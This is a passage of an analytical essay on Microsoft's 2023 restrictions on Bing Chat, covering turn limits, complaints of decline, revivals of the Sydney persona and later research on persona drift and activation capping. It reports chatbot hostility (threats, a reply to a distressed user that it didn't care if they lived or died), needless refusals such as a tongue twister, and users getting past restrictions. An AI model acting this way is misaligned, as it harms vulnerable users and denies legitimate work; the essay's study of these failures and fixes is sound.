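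Microsoft was in a much better position to run one. In its April guide, the company wrote that it updated its measurements each time it changed the product or its safeguards, and that they covered "product performance" as well as harm. It may therefore have had unpublished figures showing how much the restrictions reduced the assistant's performance.

Even a good test by an outsider would have measured the whole assistant, including its metaprompt and classifiers. To test the weights alone, someone would have had to run the February model and the later one with the same metaprompt and no classifiers, which only Microsoft, or perhaps OpenAI, could do. Without that comparison, nobody outside the companies can say whether the model's ability fell, rose or stayed the same.

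### Other reasons Bing could have seemed worse

Microsoft was making several other changes at the same time. By 17 February, a spokesperson had told Fortune (2023) that the company had already updated the service several times in response to feedback. Its release notes from the following month mention "daily incremental improvements". Any difference a tester found between Monday's Bing and Friday's therefore reflected the combined effect of all the changes made in between.

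Some of those changes were meant to improve the bot. On 18 February, the day after the cap, Parakhin announced an update for the following Thursday. OnMSFT's *Major quality improvement coming to the new Bing this week* (2023) lists two of its main parts: the model would be able to read more text at once, which should reduce mistakes in summaries, and a new system of labels should make it less confused in long conversations. Bing might therefore have become better at summarising long documents in the same week that it refused to write a user a questionnaire.

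Testers also did not all have the same version of the bot. According to TechRadar, when Parakhin announced that 90% of users should have the mode selector, the other 10% were still in a control group, which companies use to compare users with and without a change. Two testers who compared results that day could have been using different versions without knowing it.

Microsoft also had a financial reason to use weaker models. Parakhin wrote on Twitter in February that Bing's system had to "fallback on the cheaper model as much as possible to save capacity". Such a model needs less computing power and is usually less capable. A user whose question went to one could get a poorer answer even though no one had restricted or retrained anything. To the user, this would look the same as a change to the weights.

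Nobody outside Microsoft knows how often this happened in February, or whether it became more common as the company admitted more testers. Later that year, though, most people were using a mode that ran only partly on GPT-4. In August 2023, The Decoder's *Bing Chat offers 100% GPT-4 in creative and precision modes* reported that those two modes ran entirely on GPT-4, while Balanced used a combination of models. That November, Search Engine Roundtable's *Bing Chat / Microsoft Copilot Mode Usage* (2023) reported Parakhin's estimate that 60–70% of people used Balanced, which was the default and the fastest mode.

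High demand also caused ordinary errors. OnMSFT (2023) quotes Parakhin's apology on 1 March for a "Something went wrong" message, which he blamed mainly on increased load. A user who had just read that Microsoft had crippled the bot could easily mistake such an error for another restriction.

Users' expectations also rise. A tester who is delighted in the first week that a search engine can write a sonnet may, by the third week, expect a sonnet and notice that the rhymes are poor. This probably explains some of the disappointment, though nobody measured how much.

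Complaints of decline continued after Microsoft relaxed the turn limit. By August 2023, a session could run to 30 turns, yet Windows Latest (2023) found Reddit users who thought Bing was getting worse. One of them relied on it to proofread emails in their third language, but one day it gave them a list of other tools instead. The user downvoted its replies, started a new conversation and asked again, and Bing did the proofreading.

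Bing evidently still had the ability when it first refused. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same request can succeed in one session and fail in the next. A user who is refused by chance may therefore conclude that Microsoft has changed something. Some of the Reddit users suspected that the company was adjusting settings without telling users, and they may have been right, but a single refusal was not enough to show it.

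Parakhin joked about how unreliable these impressions were. In September 2023, after Microsoft had improved the Precise mode, he wrote that a few people had noticed, but had put it as "Creative has gotten worse - now even Precise is better" (Search Engine Roundtable, *Microsoft*, 2023). Those users had correctly seen that the gap between the modes had changed, but they thought Creative had declined when Precise had improved.

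Complaints that a model has declined are sometimes correct, though. Willison (2025), in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, wrote that such complaints often turn out to be unfounded, then described one that was real. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.1 gave worse answers to some requests for 56.5 hours that August because of a faulty update to the software that runs it. So an assistant can become less capable without any new restriction or change to its weights. Anthropic could confirm the fault and its timing because it had access to its own systems, but Bing's users had no such confirmation for most of what they noticed.

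The published screenshots, the "edge cases and unusual examples" that GeekWire's reporter complained of, are misleading in a different way. Suppose one chat in 10,000 was dazzling and one in 10,000 was absurdly evasive, both before and after 17 February. A million testers holding one chat each would produce about 100 of each kind. People shared the dazzling chats in the first week, when they were looking for signs of a strange new personality, and the evasive ones after the restrictions, when they were looking for damage. Readers would then see a dramatic decline even though the bot had not changed.

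Bing did change. These other explanations weaken the general claim that it had become stupid much more than they weaken the specific complaints. Fading novelty can't explain why conversations ended after five turns, and Parakhin confirmed the cause of the questionnaire problem.

### Whether Microsoft removed Sydney or only blocked it

Sydney was never a separate component that Microsoft could delete. On 18 February, when asked why Bing had such trouble with questions about itself, Parakhin wrote that it had no "self" and that his team had not given it a backstory, so it "hallucinates wildly" and earlier context could easily steer it. This fits with his later statement that the team had put a lot of effort into the bot's personality, because they had shaped its manner while the model generated the longings and grudges during conversations.

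The metaprompt and the web searches had both contributed to the Sydney character. Microsoft could rewrite the metaprompt, and banning the bot from discussing itself probably made it less likely to search for stories about Sydney. Neither step would have removed the tendency to write like Sydney from the model's weights. If Microsoft had not retrained the model by 17 February, its restrictions had only blocked the behavior and left that tendency in place.

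If so, people who got past the restrictions should have found something similar, and some did. At the end of April 2023, Cristiano Giardina launched Bring Sydney Back, a website that let people talk to a version of the character through Microsoft's own chatbot. This shows that the block was incomplete, but it is weaker evidence that the original Sydney had survived. Microsoft had brought in new models by then, and a capable model can play almost any character that a text describes to it, so this version of Sydney may have come from a description alone.

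More serious cases came in February 2024, a year after the first restrictions, by which time Microsoft had renamed the chatbot Copilot. Davalos and Bass (2024), in *Chatbots keep going rogue, as Microsoft probes AI-powered Copilot*, report that it told a user who claimed to have post-traumatic stress disorder that it didn't "care if you live or die". It accused another user of lying and asked them not to contact it again. Colin Fraser, a data scientist in Vancouver, published an exchange about suicide in which Copilot told him that he had a lot to live for, then took this back in the same reply.

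Microsoft investigated and said users had deliberately tried to fool Copilot. A spokesperson said the behaviour was limited to a few prompts written to get past its safety systems, and was "not something people will experience when using the service as intended". The company said it had strengthened its filters and was helping the system detect and block such prompts. Fraser said there had been nothing "particularly sneaky or tricky" about what he did.

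Microsoft and Fraser could both be partly right, since Microsoft was describing a group of exchanges and Fraser only his own. But his denial matters because a person in distress may ask about suicide without trying to test a chatbot, and a filter designed to detect trickery might miss that message. Microsoft said it would block the prompts and did not mention retraining the model, which suggests that the model could still write such replies.

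The exchanges reminded Davalos and Bass of the problems of early 2023, and some users announced that Sydney was back. In one of the exchanges the bot introduced itself as Copilot, and Microsoft had changed its models and instructions many times since the launch. The resemblance doesn't show where the behaviour came from, because several causes could have produced much the same screenshots. The old tendency might have survived in a later version of the same model, a new model might have learned the style from articles about Sydney, or any model might write cruel replies when a conversation leads there.

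Some version of the old model may have remained available until August 2024, when a Twitter user wrote that Microsoft had just removed it from the options in Copilot Pro, the paid version. If that was correct, people could have used a descendant of the February model for about eighteen months. But this is one user's account, and a user could not have inspected the weights to check.

The most vivid imitation of Sydney appeared the same month, when a Twitter user showed that Llama 3.1 405B, a large language model from Meta, could take on the character and rant about Kevin Roose. The user had chosen the base version, which Meta had trained to continue text but not yet to act as an assistant. A base model will continue in almost any voice from its training text, so it is well suited to this kind of imitation.

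In a passage quoted by Longreads, Roose wrote that someone had asked a version of Llama 3 how it felt about him, and it produced several bitter paragraphs that ended, "I hate Kevin Roose." The model, he pointed out, had no connection with Bing or Microsoft. For months after his column, readers had been sending him screenshots of other chatbots that seemed hostile to him, and he suspected that the bots saw him as a threat. A simpler explanation is that his name appears beside Sydney's words on many web pages, so a model trained on them may follow his name with similar text. His readers were also more likely to send him a hostile answer than a polite one.

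Gwern Branwen had predicted this in February 2023. He wrote that Microsoft could neuter its current model and erase Sydney from its own training data, but that it was already too late, because future models would learn the character from every article, tweet and comment about Sydney. *Sydney Telling Fables on AI and Humans* calls this kind of spread, through text that people copy and discuss, "memetic". It can happen even if no part of Bing's model survives. Llama's rant is good evidence of what was in Meta's training text, but not of whether Microsoft ever removed the tendency from its own model.

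## Whether a narrower fix was possible

If the model still had the tendency to write like Sydney, Microsoft needed another way to prevent hostile replies before it could safely lift its restrictions. It began loosening them within days, raising the turn limit eight times between 21 February and 1 June 2023, and it revised the metaprompt at least twice to stop the bot from refusing harmless requests. This record is the best evidence on whether Microsoft could have stopped the hostility without restricting everyone else as much. Later research on long conversations also allows a test of the company's diagnosis.

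### How fast the turn limit rose

| Date in 2023 | Turns per session | Turns per day |
|---|---|---|
| 17 February | 5 | 50 |
| 21 February | 6 | 60 |
| 24 February | 6 | 100 |
| Early March | 8 | 100 |
| 7 March | 8 | 120 |
| 8 March | 10 | 120 |
| 13 March | 15 | 150 |
| 25 March | 20 | 200 |
| 1 June | 30 | 300 |

Executives announced most of the increases on Twitter, so the dates are fairly certain. Neowin's *Bing Chat now supports 100 daily turns in Microsoft's latest update* (2023) quotes Parakhin's tweet of 24 February. The move to eight turns is harder to date. Neowin's *Bing Chat now has eight turns for each session* reports that Microsoft made the change without a blog post in the week it introduced the tone modes. On 6 March the session limit fell back to six by mistake, and Parakhin apologised the next day. Digital Trends' *Microsoft is slowly lifting Bing Chat’s restrictive turn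 limits* (2023) reported the ten-turn limit, and *Microsoft ups Bing AI chats per session and day limits* (Huculak, 2023) dates the 20-turn limit to 25 March. Jordi Ribas, who led engineering for Bing, announced the last increase in a tweet reproduced in Neowin's *Microsoft Bing Chat expands to 300 daily turns and 30 in-session turns* (2023).

According to Microsoft, 90% of sessions before the cap had ended within seven turns. The eight-turn limit, which came roughly two weeks after Microsoft first imposed the cap, would therefore have let about nine in ten sessions run to their natural end.

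The increase of 13 March matters more for the diagnosis. Microsoft had said that the trouble arose in sessions of 15 or more questions. Neowin (2023) quotes the tweet in which Yusuf Mehdi raised the limit to 15, just 24 days after the cap was imposed. By the end of the month users could go well past that length. In June they could reopen a chat that had reached its limit and continue it, according to Microsoft's *Bing Preview Release Notes*. Either something other than the cap was now keeping the hostility down, or Microsoft had decided to accept what remained.

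### Whether the hostility came back

Microsoft's staff reported no trouble as the limit rose. Parakhin said on 7 March that the higher limit seemed to be "holding up fine", according to Endicott's *Bing Chat limits have been raised to 10 chats per session*. A day later, Mehdi credited "steady progress with quality of experience" for the ten-turn limit. Tech Newsday's *Microsoft increases Bing Chat’s session limit* (2023) reported that Microsoft tried the 20-turn limit over a weekend and that Michael Schechter, a vice president, said everything looked to be working well.

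All three men worked for the company, and none of them gave figures. A weekend is also a short time to test for a rare fault. If, for example, 10,000 sessions went past 15 turns that weekend and each had a one in 5,000 chance of turning hostile, the expected number of hostile chats would have been two, but there would have been about a one in seven chance of seeing none.

Very long chats may have been rare. Parakhin said in September that nobody reached 30 turns, which was surely an exaggeration, but if long chats had become rare, a lack of complaints is weak evidence about how the bot behaved in them.

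The bot was also still ending conversations itself. If it closed a chat at the third turn, no one could see whether it would have become hostile by the twelfth, so these early endings could have hidden a fault that the higher limits would otherwise have exposed.

Parakhin also announced the new tagging system for telling the two speakers apart on 24 February. This was a narrower fix because it addressed one of the suspected causes and took nothing away from users. New models followed on 1 March. If the hostility had declined by mid-March, nobody outside the company could tell which change was responsible.

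Isolated hostile replies appeared later, such as Copilot's in February 2024, but the reports don't link them to longer sessions. There was probably no second wave as large as the first, since more than a million people had access and the press would have wanted to publish another transcript like Roose's. This is enough to conclude that Bing did not need a five-turn limit for long, but not that Microsoft could have managed without one on 17 February, when the tagging system and the new models were not ready.

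### Undoing the excess caution

Version 96 went live on 28 February, five days late, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Bing Chat AI v96 Live* (2023). Parakhin promised fewer unexplained refusals and fewer hallucinations. Those aims might conflict, because a bot that answers more questions has more chances to make something up.

In release notes from about the same time, Microsoft wrote that it had improved some behaviours that "unnecessarily constrained responses or made them appear defensive or adversarial". If that is accurate, one round of changes made the bot both less restricted and less hostile, so Microsoft did not have to choose between the two. Microsoft also announced a counter with coloured lights under each reply, which showed users how many turns they had left. The counter did not remove any restriction, but it gave users such as programmers a chance to save their code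 before the session ended.

The new tone modes let users choose Precise, for shorter answers closer to the search results, Creative, for longer and more descriptive ones, or Balanced, which fell in between. A Gizmodo reporter asked each mode for its opinion on bears. Precise replied that it had no personal opinions and listed some facts, while the other two called bears fascinating, and Creative added some facts about the Chicago Bears football team. The modes were less predictable when asked for an essay on the Gettysburg Address. Creative and Balanced offered only outlines, but Precise, which was meant to give the shortest answers, wrote three paragraphs.

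The reporter then asked Creative mode where Sydney had gone. It answered that Sydney was not its name and that it had no emotions. When the reporter asked whether it was having an existential crisis, Bing ended the conversation. So Microsoft had let the bot give opinions on bears again but still barred it from discussing its inner life. The company could evidently loosen one restriction without touching another, whereas on 17 February users had lost several things at once.

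Version 98 followed on 5 April, with the fix for refusals first and the fix for disengagement second. On 25 April Parakhin announced that his team had cut "the most egregious category" of disengagement by more than two-thirds, according to Neowin's *Bing Chat rolls out another big disengagement rate improvement update* (2023). Search Engine Roundtable asked him which category he meant and got no answer. The figure is hard to interpret without the starting rate, because a fall from 9% of chats to 3% would have been far more noticeable to users than one from 0.03% to 0.01%.

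Around the end of April, Microsoft acknowledged in its notes *Bing Chat now with Travel and Recipe Grounding Improvements* that the assistant was still ending chats unnecessarily, and gave Bing's two stock closing messages as examples. Neowin listed more work on this problem among the plans for June. In August, Windows Latest showed Bing refusing to help write a tongue twister in Compose, the text-drafting tool in Microsoft's browser.

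Microsoft relaxed the turn limit much faster than it fixed the unnecessary refusals. After six months, Bing could still refuse a tongue twister.

### The trade-off between creative and grounded answers

Parakhin described a difficulty on Twitter that might seem to rule out a narrower fix. He wrote that his team could make Bing very creative or very grounded, but that it was "super-hard to get both". A user suggested letting people choose the temperature, a setting that controls how much chance enters into a model's choice of words. Parakhin answered that his team was adding a similar control, though not exactly the temperature, and this became the three modes.

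This trade-off is real, but it is between invention and accuracy, and hostility is a separate problem. A chatbot can write an inventive poem without threatening its reader, and it can be rude while giving correct cinema times. The two problems overlap because Bing's declarations of love and its claims that it could hack people were inventions. A bot that stuck closely to search results would have produced fewer of them. That would justify a stricter mode for people who wanted facts, but it wouldn't justify preventing the bot from writing long stories for people who wanted fiction.

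Grounding would also have done little to prevent the quarrels. Microsoft's April guide counts a reply as grounded if the input sources support it, and those sources include the recent conversation. A false claim that Bing made at turn three could therefore count as support for the same claim at turn eight. In the *Avatar* chat, the bot wrote that the year was 2022 and then kept defending that claim.

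### Later research on long conversations

Microsoft's main explanation was that long chats confuse the model. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues at Microsoft and Salesforce measured an effect of this kind on a large scale in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025). They took tasks whose answers they could score automatically and broke each instruction into pieces.

One task was a school arithmetic problem about how long Jay needs to get 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and two melt every 15 minutes. In the single-turn version, the model read the whole problem at once. In the other version, it first read only a question about when Jay would be ready, and a second model playing the user then supplied at most one more fact per turn until the first model had the same information.

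The team ran more than 200,000 such conversations with 15 models on six kinds of task, including writing code and summarising documents. Scores fell by an average of 39% when the information arrived piece by piece. The models kept about 95% of their original performance when they received all the pieces as a list in one message, so the rewording did not cause the drop.

Laban and colleagues also ran each conversation ten times to separate ability from luck. A model's score in its best runs fell by only 16%, but the gap between its best and worst runs more than doubled. The models could usually still do the task. They failed because they answered before they had all the facts, guessed the missing ones and then relied on their own wrong answers. Bing did something similar with the release date of *Avatar*.

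So Microsoft was right that conversation makes these models less reliable, but the results give little support to a limit of five turns. The loss appeared as soon as the team spread an instruction over two turns, and it barely changed with as many as eight. A translation task showed no loss, because the model could deal with each new pair of sentences separately. On this evidence, the loss depends on whether the user's later messages change the task, which a turn counter can't detect.

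Laban and colleagues advise users to start again in a new chat, which is roughly what Microsoft forced people to do with its broom icon. But they add a step that Bing lacked, in which the user first asks the model to consolidate everything they have told it and then pastes the result into the new chat. A programmer who had reached Bing's limit in the middle of a bug could have carried over the description, the error message and the failed fixes. Under the cap, asking for that summary would have used one of the five turns. Microsoft could have produced it automatically, but that would have required the extra model call that Parakhin wanted to avoid.

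Repeating the facts in the same conversation helps less than starting a new one. When the simulated user restated everything in one last message, GPT-4o's average score rose from 59 to 77, but it averaged 93 when it had the full instruction from the start. About half of the loss remained, presumably because the model's earlier mistakes were still in the conversation.

The simulated users in that study were cooperative and always supplied every fact in the end. *ThReadMed-QA* (March 2026) used questions that real patients had asked in sequence, and reports that GPT-5's score dropped from 75.2 on the first question to 59.0 on later questions. Bing also looked things up before it answered, but web search does not solve the problem. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) compared several document-retrieval methods and found that all of them left a gap between single-turn and multi-turn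 answers, with the largest drop for the method that had been best on single questions.

Researchers have since found narrower remedies. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) attributes the lost performance to the model misreading what the user wants, and recovers much of it by rewriting the user's messages before the model reads them. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) trained models to answer an instruction spread across several messages as they would if it were given all at once. In conversation, these models reached 92–100% of their single-turn performance. The models were small, but the method doesn't need a stronger model as a teacher, because each model learns from its own single-turn answers.

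All of this research measured wrong answers, not insults. It supports Microsoft's claim that the model could become confused, but a model can give wrong answers without becoming rude.

### Later research on drifting out of character

Hostility is closer to what researchers call persona drift, in which a chatbot gradually stops behaving like the assistant its developers trained. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) looked for this drift in the activations of three openly available models. Activations are the numbers a model computes while it processes text. The researchers had each model play 275 characters, from a consultant to a ghost, and recorded its average activations for each one. They then subtracted the average over all the characters from the average for the model's ordinary assistant manner. The result is a direction among the activations, called the Assistant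 Axis, and a reply's position along it indicates how assistant-like the model is at that moment.

The team next had each model talk with another model that played the user, in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations for each of four subjects. In chats about coding and writing, the models stayed close to the assistant end. In chats that resembled therapy, and in philosophical discussions of AI and self-awareness, they moved well away from it, although nobody was trying to trick them.

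Conversation length mattered less than one might expect. The content of the user's latest message predicted well where the next reply would fall on the axis (R² between 0.53 and 0.77, where 1 is perfect prediction), but it predicted poorly how far that reply would move from the previous one. Drift was greatest when users pressed the model to reflect on itself, demanded to know what it experienced, asked for a particular literary voice or disclosed emotional distress. Practical questions tended to bring the assistant back.

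These findings fit the February chats better than Microsoft's account does. Roose asked about a shadow self, and von Hagen asked whether Bing valued its rules above his safety. A model that reacts mainly to the latest message can go wrong on the first turn, as Bing very likely did with von Hagen. Ben Thompson had noticed that Bing tended to drop the Sydney character after it delivered search results, which resembles the effect of practical questions. The findings also suggest that the ban on Bing discussing itself was better targeted than the turn limit. They don't explain the *Avatar* quarrel, which was about a date, or why the bot went straight back to talking about love after it gave Roose the advice he wanted on buying a rake.

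The axis can also serve as a brake. Lu and colleagues call their method activation capping, and it changes the activations at certain layers by one rule:

$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\ 0)$$

Here *h* stands for the activations, *v* for the axis, ⟨*h*, *v*⟩ for the position along it and *τ* for the lowest position allowed. Suppose *v* has length one and *τ* is 10. If a reply is at 12, the bracket gives zero and nothing changes. If it falls to 7, the bracket gives −3, and the rule adds 3*v* to bring it back to 10. The model therefore runs as usual until it leaves its normal range.

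The researchers tested capping on two of the models with 1,100 prompts that told the model to play a harmful character. Capping cut harmful replies by nearly 60% without lowering the overall results on four tests, which covered following instructions, general knowledge, arithmetic and emotional understanding. In one replayed conversation, a user was coming to believe that the model was conscious. Without capping, the model called the user "a pioneer of the new kind of mind". With capping, it discussed the question cautiously and continued the conversation, whereas Bing had ended conversations on the subject.

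Capping looks like the narrow fix that Microsoft's critics wanted, though it has some weaknesses. The team chose the best settings using the same tests it reported results on, which tends to make a method look better than it is. Without capping, the harmful prompts worked between 65% and 89% of the time across the three models, so a 60% cut still leaves roughly a quarter to a third of them working. None of the tests measured creative writing, where users complained most that Bing had become dull. Requests for a distinctive voice also move a model away from the assistant end, so a cap might make its stories blander.

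Capping also holds a model near whatever character its developers gave it. In Llama, one of the three models, "edgy" was among the traits least like the default assistant. If the deliberate edge that Parakhin later described was part of Bing's default character, capping might have preserved some of it. To remove that edge, Microsoft would have had to change the character before capping it.

Other work supports the idea that a company can adjust a model's character without damaging its abilities. Lu and colleagues built on persona vectors, a 2025 method from some of the same researchers, which finds directions for single traits such as flattery and can detect when further training has shifted those traits. *PERSONA* (2026) reports that steering a model's personality in a similar way left its scores for general knowledge and truthfulness unchanged or slightly better. However, the method hardly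 intervened on the knowledge test, so the result is weaker evidence than it seems.

*ContextEcho* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) offers a much simpler remedy. The team copied long programming sessions at various points and asked the copies unrelated questions, such as which programming language the model liked best. In one session, 17 of 23 models had become clearly less assistant-like than after meaningless text of the same length, so the session's content, and not only its length, had caused the drift. The drift was often present at the earliest point the team checked. Replacing the earlier conversation with a summary didn't reliably remove it, so summarizing may not help when a model's tone has soured, even though it helps when the model has lost its train of thought.

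A short exchange, inserted once, did work for nearly all the models. It reminded the model of its role and showed it the expected kind of answer. Control exchanges suggested that the wording hardly mattered and that an interruption was enough to reset the model's manner. But the drift in this study consisted mostly of models saying they liked Python, and nobody has shown that the same reminder would stop a model that was already threatening someone.

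Reminders make sense if a model follows its instructions less closely as a chat grows. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which an older model, Llama 2, drifted from its assigned character within eight rounds. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) gives the proposed explanation, which is that the model pays less attention to the instructions at the top as the conversation gets longer. The Llama 2 result is the best support in the research for a short cap, since five turns is less than eight.

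But the outcome then depends on the manner the model falls back on. *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) instructed three recent models to be sarcastic or cold and found that, over 100 turns, they drifted back towards their usual manner. A long chat can therefore make a well-trained model more polite. Bing's model had probably received much less of the training that produces a polite manner, so there was less to keep it civil as the metaprompt's influence faded. That would be an argument for the safety researchers' remedy over Microsoft's.

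Even the newest models still have problems with social behaviour in long chats. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) checks models for faults such as flattery and talking as if they were human. In continued conversations, GPT-6 Astra failed 24% of the checks, and the best model, Grok 4.7, failed 20%. These faults would have embarrassed Microsoft much less than Sydney's threats did, but they suggest that long conversations still need attention despite training.

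### What Microsoft could have used in February 2023

Microsoft could not have used persona vectors, activation capping or the training method of Chen and colleagues, because the first was not published until 2025 and the other two until 2026. Steering a model from inside also requires access to its activations, which the Bing team may not have had. Microsoft also had no study like Laban's showing that a conversation can go wrong by the second turn.

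Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) already existed and was the most promising way to make the bot less hostile without shortening chats. Microsoft could not have collected ratings, trained a model and tested it in the day between Roose's column and the chat limits, but it could have done so before the launch, as OpenAI reportedly advised.

Microsoft could have tried easier measures that needed only text and software, such as inserting a reminder of the bot's role every few turns or carrying a summary of the user's task into each new session. Ding and colleagues published their test of a reminder three years later, but any engineer who could edit the metaprompt could have tried one that week. It is unknown whether a reminder would have worked on the February model.

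Microsoft could also have ended only the chats that were going wrong. It already had classifiers that recognised some threats. If one session in 1,000 had turned hostile, a million sessions would have included 1,000 hostile ones. A classifier that caught 90% of those and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest would have stopped 900 hostile chats and interrupted about 10,000 harmless ones, or eleven for every hostile chat it stopped. Those interruptions would have infuriated some users, but by Microsoft's figures the five-turn cap would have interrupted at least 100,000 of the same million sessions.

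These rates are invented, and the real classifiers may have been worse. A selective cut-off would also have let 100 hostile chats through, at a time when a single screenshot could make the news. For a company that had one day to act, a counter was the safer choice because it did not depend on judging what a chat contained. The case for it weakened with each week Microsoft had to test something better, and by mid-March the company had raised the limit to 15.
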